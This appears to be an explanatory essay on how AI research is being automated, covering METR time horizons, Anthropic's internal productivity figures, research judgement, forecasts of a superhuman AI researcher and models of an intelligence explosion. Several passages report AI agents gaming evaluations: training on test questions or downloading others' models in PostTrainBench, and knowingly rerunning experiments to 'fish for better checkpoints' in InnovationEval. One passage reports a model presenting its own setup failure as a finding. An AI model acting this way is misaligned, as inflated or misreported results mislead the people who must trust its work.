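Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, so its horizon at 80% reliability is only four hours.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

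The human times are also for people who are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a full day of an experienced employee's work.

### What METR found in November 2026

Anthropic traces the growth through its own models. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, the longest duration METR's tasks could reliably measure.

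METR therefore added much longer tasks. In its November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate of doubling every seven months. If the trend continued for another year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

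The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

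Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can hide changes in how fast AI is improving.

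Calibrating long tasks takes a lot of expert time. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The results also became more sensitive to how METR analysed them as models came to solve most of the older tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

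On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now match or beat the skilled people it tested, so comparing the two no longer shows the limits of the models' ability. METR has also added open-ended tasks, which its researchers have to judge themselves because no program can score them. Models are improving at open-ended work but still do badly at some of it.

### From passing tests to doing research

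*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject almost half of the code that passes the tests on SWE-bench, because of poor code quality and failure to follow a project's conventions. This probably matters less for AI research than for ordinary software, since researchers can throw away the code for a quick experiment once they have the result. It matters more for the shared code that every training run uses.

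PostTrainBench, a benchmark released in March 2026, comes closer to AI research. An agent receives a language model trained only to predict text, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score on a particular test as much as possible. The agent must find or create its own data, choose a training method, run it and fix whatever goes wrong. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers trained. Agents beat the developers on some narrow goals. One agent's model scored 89% on a test of using software tools, against 67% for the developers' version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model someone else had already trained. The comparison favours the developers, who had far more time and computing power, and newer agents may do much better.

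The research organisation Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. He uses models' ECI scores to estimate their METR time horizons at 80% reliability, then compares these estimates with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend.

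We should expect some of this gap even if METR's measurements are right. If the companies time tasks by how long their own staff would take, the same task will count as shorter than it would if METR's newcomers were timed. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its results as a whole. The slower growth is a bigger problem for forecasters than the gap, because it suggests METR's doubling time may not apply to the work that produces better AI.

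### Figures from inside Anthropic

AI companies can observe this work directly, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table shows how Anthropic arrived at each figure.

| Anthropic's figure | How Anthropic arrived at it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of new code in May 2026 | Counted the lines added to its main codebase that it could trace to Claude | A trivial line counts as much as a crucial one |
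| The typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Counted lines per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Research staff produced about 4 times as much with AI | Took the median answer from 130 employees in March 2026 | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026 | Had another copy of Claude judge whether real sessions succeeded without corrections | The judge is also an AI, and the mix of tasks changes |
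| AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026 | Assessed 378 categories of task | Depends on how the company divides up its work |

The first figure may well be too low. Anthropic can't trace all the code that Claude writes, and the code not attributed to Claude includes files that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

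The last figure, which was only 1% in March, is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion because it covers research as well as coding and reflects how much people still have to do.

Anthropic also gives an example of Claude debugging with little help. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken a person two or three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it shows that Claude can do this kind of work but not how often it succeeds.

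In a more systematic test, each new Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would gain far less. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows that they became much better in one year at pursuing a fixed goal by trial and error.

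In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings, although people chose the problem and the scoring. The method they found did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

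### From more code to more research

Anthropic says its figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research doesn't speed up by the same factor, because the work other than coding limits how much faster each project goes, as in the earlier 100-day example. People also use code for less important work when code takes less effort to write.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from the extra code that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code was as useful and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree. Such a calculation can use a common economic model called Cobb-Douglas, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and other work are equally important, both powers are one half, so eight times as much code with the same amount of other work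 yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

In this model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. A commenter on Kwa's estimate considered what would happen if it couldn't. Suppose every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time on each. Even if coding then took no time, they could complete only twice as many projects, using twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would mean that researchers had moved to projects that need more code, or that much of the new code added little to research.

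### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast models improve is a better way to find out whether research has sped up. METR did this in the assessment that found Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

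The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models that the company hasn't released. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates that the rate increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give increases of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

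When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks have clear answers, so the estimate is also weak evidence about progress on messier work.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

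Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The agreement between Anthropic's and METR's estimates is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on Anthropic's data.

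### Why doubling progress takes so much more work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose each normally adds one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, algorithms must add three. Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
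2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important in a Cobb-Douglas model, and only the work increases, it has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. That means between 4 and 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more help from AI, and Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is now about tenfold.

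A tenfold increase here is like every researcher fitting ten days of work into one, rather than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff say they now get about a 12-fold benefit from AI, which is close to Cotra's guess.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, and in May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Cotra's result is also very sensitive to the first number, the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised by a 1.3-fold or a threefold acceleration. With the equal contributions in step 1, a 1.3-fold acceleration would require algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast, and therefore about 2.6 times as much work, while a threefold acceleration would require 25 times as much.

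### What forecasters made of it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions forward in November 2026, mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly matches crediting AI with 80% of a 0.9-fold increase in speed, which adds about 0.7 to the original rate of 1. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

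They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They reach their forecast by several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the cases that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
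| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because nearly all depend on data from Anthropic. The earliest is also fragile, because its predicted date moved later when the group also required its model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

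None of the methods in the table extrapolates METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explained that nobody knows what horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

### Whether execution still limits research

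At Anthropic, the speed of coding no longer seems to be the main limit on research. One employee says people have the ideas and the models can implement and test them about ten times faster than before. The company says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Making Claude generate code another ten times faster would probably help little.

Long projects also require high reliability. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and an AI system gets each one right 99% of the time but never notices its mistakes. It will complete the project correctly only 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will succeed 90% of the time. Real agents notice some of their mistakes, so they can correct many errors by debugging. But until a company can trust the result of a long project, someone has to check it, and waiting for that check reduces the benefit of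 the AI's speed.

AI can do part of the checking. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past code changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on its website. The reviewer is useful, since good engineers had missed these bugs, but about two-thirds of them would still have got through.

Execution therefore still limits research wherever people have to supervise the work closely, which was about three-quarters of the work in August. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so the public can't tell how much of that supervision goes to correcting Claude's execution and how much to deciding what Claude should work on.

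## Choosing problems and judging results

Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, includes deciding which problems matter, which experiments are worth running, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic describes it as an area where people still have an advantage over Claude.

Judgement has at least five parts. The table illustrates them with the example of a researcher who wants a model to learn mathematics from fewer practice problems. The times in the table are rough, but they matter because both people and AI systems learn faster when they find out sooner whether they were right.

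| Part of judgement | Example | When the researcher finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Have the model explain its own mistakes and learn from the explanations | Days, once someone tests the idea |
| Predicting which ideas will work | Expect this to help more than buying extra practice problems | Days, after testing both |
| Choosing the next experiment | Try the idea on a small model before a large one | Hours or days |
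| Noticing errors | Spot that some test questions had leaked into the training data | Possibly never |
| Seeing which finding matters | Realise that the gain grows with the size of the model | Months or years |

### Why choosing well matters when experiments are scarce

An AI company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. If it can run 100 a month and one idea in twenty works, researchers who choose at random get five successes. Researchers who choose ideas that work twice as often get ten, so they make twice the progress with the same compute. Writing the code faster would add nothing, because the chips are already busy.

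Even a mediocre screening model can help when ideas are easy to generate. If AI proposes 400 ideas a month, of which 20 would work, and a company can test about 100, testing ideas at random yields about five successes. A screening model that classifies 77% of the good ideas and 77% of the bad ones correctly would pass about 15 good ideas and 87 bad ones. The company could test nearly all of these and get about 15 successes. A model that is right 64% of the time would pass about 150 ideas, and the company would get eight or nine successes from the 100 it could test.

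Successes also differ in value. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. One thought that a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, and that automated researchers might run more of these. Another thought that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. Screening is also riskier when ideas differ in value. If one of the 20 good ideas is worth as much as the other 19 together, the screening model has a 23% chance of throwing away half the possible gains.

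Anthropic argues that AI could greatly accelerate research even if it never acquired good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up less than 10% of the work. If that share is 5% and AI does everything else, the same people can direct twenty times as many projects. But the company won't have the chips to run twenty times as many experiments, so its people will have to choose among many more candidates. Choosing well will matter more than it does now.

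### What AI researchers think is missing

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss these questions and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

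In sixteen of the interviews, participants mentioned something that could constrain the automation of AI research. Compute came up in eleven and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Many thought AI lacked creativity, although Field and colleagues don't give a number. Two thought it lacked the ability to validate ideas, because it can easily produce many but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

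These two diagnoses call for different remedies. If AI lacks creativity, the best idea never appears on its list, so a better screening model can't find it. If AI can't validate ideas well, the best idea is already on the list and the company needs a better way to recognise it. One doctoral student suggested that AI may struggle with both because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

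The counts show what came up in conversation, which is weak evidence about what limits research. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and only one member of the team identified the themes. Participants at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. All the participants were talking about the models of 2025.

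### Generating ideas

AI can generate research ideas that look respectable. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, though this is a low bar because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

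Epoch AI set a higher standard with InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It tests whether AI can match a real human discovery that it has never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method.

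On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and after adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The comparison disadvantages the models because human researchers tried a great many ideas that year and Epoch AI picked one of the successes. Few individual researchers could be sure of matching that success with a fixed budget. Owen and Bye also think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

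Newer models that were probably trained on the SDPO paper still fell short of its results, so having the idea wasn't enough. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, which suggests that it couldn't tell a bad idea from a bad implementation.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can have original ideas, such as Claude's suggestion about theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped solve long-open problems.

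However, mathematicians had decided long ago that these problems were worth solving, so Claude didn't need to judge whether the Riemann hypothesis mattered. Lean could then check whether the proof was right. An AI company has no comparable list of training methods that it knows to be both possible and important.

### Predicting which ideas will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing research ideas would work better. The researchers collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and recorded which idea won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's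 knowledge cutoff.

The trained system chose the better idea 77% of the time. Wen and colleagues report that leading models without this training did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. This slightly understates those models' performance. A model got credit only if it chose the better idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing randomly each time would have scored about 25%, while GPT-4.1 scored about 50%.

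Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| The trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the majority vote but only two more than the best experts, a small margin on a small sample. A researcher deciding how to spend a month would also think for longer than nine minutes. The experts' poor performance is more surprising. If they are typical, human judgement about other people's ideas may be easier for AI to match than researchers assume.

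Published papers are also an unusual sample, because many failed ideas are never published. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 35 unpublished projects from an earlier study of AI-generated ideas, and it was 63.6% accurate. This test is closer to screening new ideas inside a company. In the example of the company with room for 100 experiments, accuracy at about that level would raise the number of successes by around 70%.

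A later experiment suggests that the predictor doesn't have to be a large model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A model with only 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training on most of these pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. The training and test ideas came from the same years, which makes this a weaker test of foresight than predicting later papers. However, Mule and colleagues also found some transfer to newer results in other fields.

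Neither experiment shows whether a model could recognise the rare idea that is worth more than all the others. A system can predict most ordinary comparisons correctly and still reject that idea, perhaps because it looks unlike past successes.

### Choosing the next experiment

Much of the daily work of research is deciding what to try next. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

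Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when researchers chose poorly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time.

By a rough calculation, a model that wins 64% of comparisons with weak human choices and 20% with strong ones would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of human choices were weak (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Anthropic's researchers probably make weak choices less often than that, so letting Claude make every choice would have made their research worse. Claude could still help as a second opinion if the researchers could tell when its suggestion was better.

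Claude agents chose all their own experiments and far outperformed two human researchers at getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The agents also had 800 hours, ten times as many as the researchers if each person worked one 40-hour week. The computing cost about $22.50 an hour, which was still far cheaper than hiring people to do the same work.

These agents could try an idea, see its score and try another, so they didn't need to predict very well which ideas would work. Their success shows that persistent trial and error can make up for limited judgement when each trial takes little computing time. If each trial had taken a large share of a company's chips for a week, the agents could have tried far fewer ideas. People had also made some of the most important judgements in advance by choosing the problem and deciding how to score it.

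### Noticing errors and seeing what matters

AI is useful for routine monitoring. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, compared with 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Watching a run for known kinds of failure is also easier than noticing that an experiment doesn't measure what it should.

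Epoch AI's tests on its own work include examples of the harder kind. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. A person who submitted any of the results would have had to revise it.

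In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have looked at a few of the empty answers and found the mistake. Models also suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

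The newest models still had similar weaknesses in November. Hong found that in research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. That preference would be especially damaging in an automated loop, because a system that overrates its own results is less likely to improve them. Progress has been quick, though. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch AI's standards on average in the November round, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%.

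In InnovationEval, when Sol and Fable 5 couldn't find a better technique, they repeated almost identical training runs and used the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the technique is useless. The models' notes show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

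These models detected the error and went ahead anyway, so better judgement alone wouldn't have prevented it. Training that rewards high scores may have caused this behaviour. It slows research about as much as missing the error would, because a person has to check every result.

### One ability or practice with feedback

The prediction experiments suggest that judgement is not a single ability that comes with general intelligence, since a small model with the right practice beat the generally more capable GPT-5. GPT-4.1 also improved from about 50% to 77% after learning the outcomes of 6,000 past comparisons. A researcher who learned the outcomes of 50 comparisons a year would need 120 years to see that many.

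Practice is not the only factor, however. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model whose knowledge of AI research ended almost three years earlier, and its accuracy rose only from 45% to 53.7%. Claude's choice of next steps also improved with successive general-purpose models, from 51% to 64% in five months. Anthropic suggests that judgement may be another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, like explaining jokes.

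The most plausible account combines the two. Judgement seems to be a set of skills that all benefit from general ability and knowledge, but each skill also needs practice with feedback. AI companies can provide plenty of practice at predicting outcomes and choosing next steps, since every experiment they run produces another example. They can also plant errors in experiments and train models to find them.

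Practice at recognizing which findings matter is much harder to provide. The transformer's importance became clear only after years of further work, and few discoveries like it exist to learn from. The doctoral student in Field and colleagues' study pointed out that nobody can reliably identify such an idea in advance. This lack of practice will slow AI research only a little if the research depends mainly on many small improvements, but it could become the binding constraint if the research soon needs a new approach.

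### Whether easy checking explains the pattern

A popular explanation for AI's uneven abilities is that it does best where answers are easy to check. Easy checks help in training, which could explain why Epoch AI found progress accelerating mainly in programming and mathematics. They also help during a task, because an agent can keep trying until something passes. This fits the success of the agents in Anthropic's supervision project, and Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at those involving judgement.

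But ease of checking doesn't fully explain some results. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks to do with inference, although a program can usually test whether code works and how fast it runs. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Work in both fields is easy to check, so the difference must have another cause, such as what each company trained its model to do.

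InnovationEval also gave its agents a clear numerical score, and they still did badly. Each check required a training run, and the score varied by chance. A score helps most when it is reliable and takes little compute to obtain, but scores in AI research often meet neither condition.

One analysis looked for an explanation in the software tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could easily check its score, whether it could improve the score in small steps, and whether known methods were enough. The analysis then compared four recent models' success rate on each task with the rate predicted from the task's length. For example, if a task's length implied a 50% success rate and the models succeeded 70% of the time, the task was 20 percentage points easier for AI than expected.

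Almost none of the properties had a clear effect. Tasks that known methods could solve were somewhat easier for AI than their length implied, but this result was barely significant on one of three measures. The analysis doesn't refute the idea that checking matters, because it includes only tasks that a program can grade. GPT-5.4's grades may also have been inaccurate, and the properties tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

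If easy checking does matter, AI companies could make up for weak judgement by testing more ideas on small models. That works only when results on small models carry over to large ones. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed pointed out that some techniques fail on small models but succeed on large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, but it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. An automated researcher that relied on small experiments could have rejected the technique.

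## How much each improvement must add to research

If AI took over every task in AI research, progress would probably jump to a faster pace but might then slow again because, as Thorstad argued, ideas get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of such ideas from language models, removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and the next one takes more work. An explosion is still possible if better software adds to the research workforce quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty.

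Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies of the researcher. The next doubling takes more papers, but there are also more researchers to write them. The table compares a case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

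| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers, if tripling | Months | Papers, if rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, progress slows because the workforce only doubles each time. If each takes one and a half times as much, progress accelerates, and the model, taken literally, implies infinitely many doublings within eight months. If each took exactly twice as much, every doubling would take two months.

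### Deriving the condition

Chan, Winter and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ measures the benefit of extra labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Economists usually expect λ to be 1 or less because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β, so a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress.

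Full automation changes this by making the amount of labour depend on the quality of the software:

1. If software is twice as good, the same chips supply twice as much research labour. So E = kA, where k is a constant.
2. Replacing E with kA gives a growth rate of (kA)^λ / A^β. This equals c × A^(λ−β), where c is another constant, k^λ.
3. The growth rate rises with A only if λ − β is positive, which means λ must be greater than β.
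4. Defining r as λ/β, the condition is r > 1.

This ratio, r, measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 when the work triples and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

Progress could still be fast for a while if r were below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year.

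### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan, Winter and colleagues averaged figures for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so their ratio, r, is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

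They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. The next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress would become ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine gives a total of about 17 months, after which progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

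The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when automation first adds a huge workforce. Forethought's rough guess is that this jump would shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took one month, the same nine doublings would take less than four months.

However, a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone. The timing also depends on the difference between the exponents. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, which is only somewhat slower than with a λ of 1.40. But if r were below 1, progress would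 never accelerate.

### What past software progress suggests

Researchers estimate r from human research. If doubling research effort in a field makes the quality of its software double more than once, r is above 1 in that field.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

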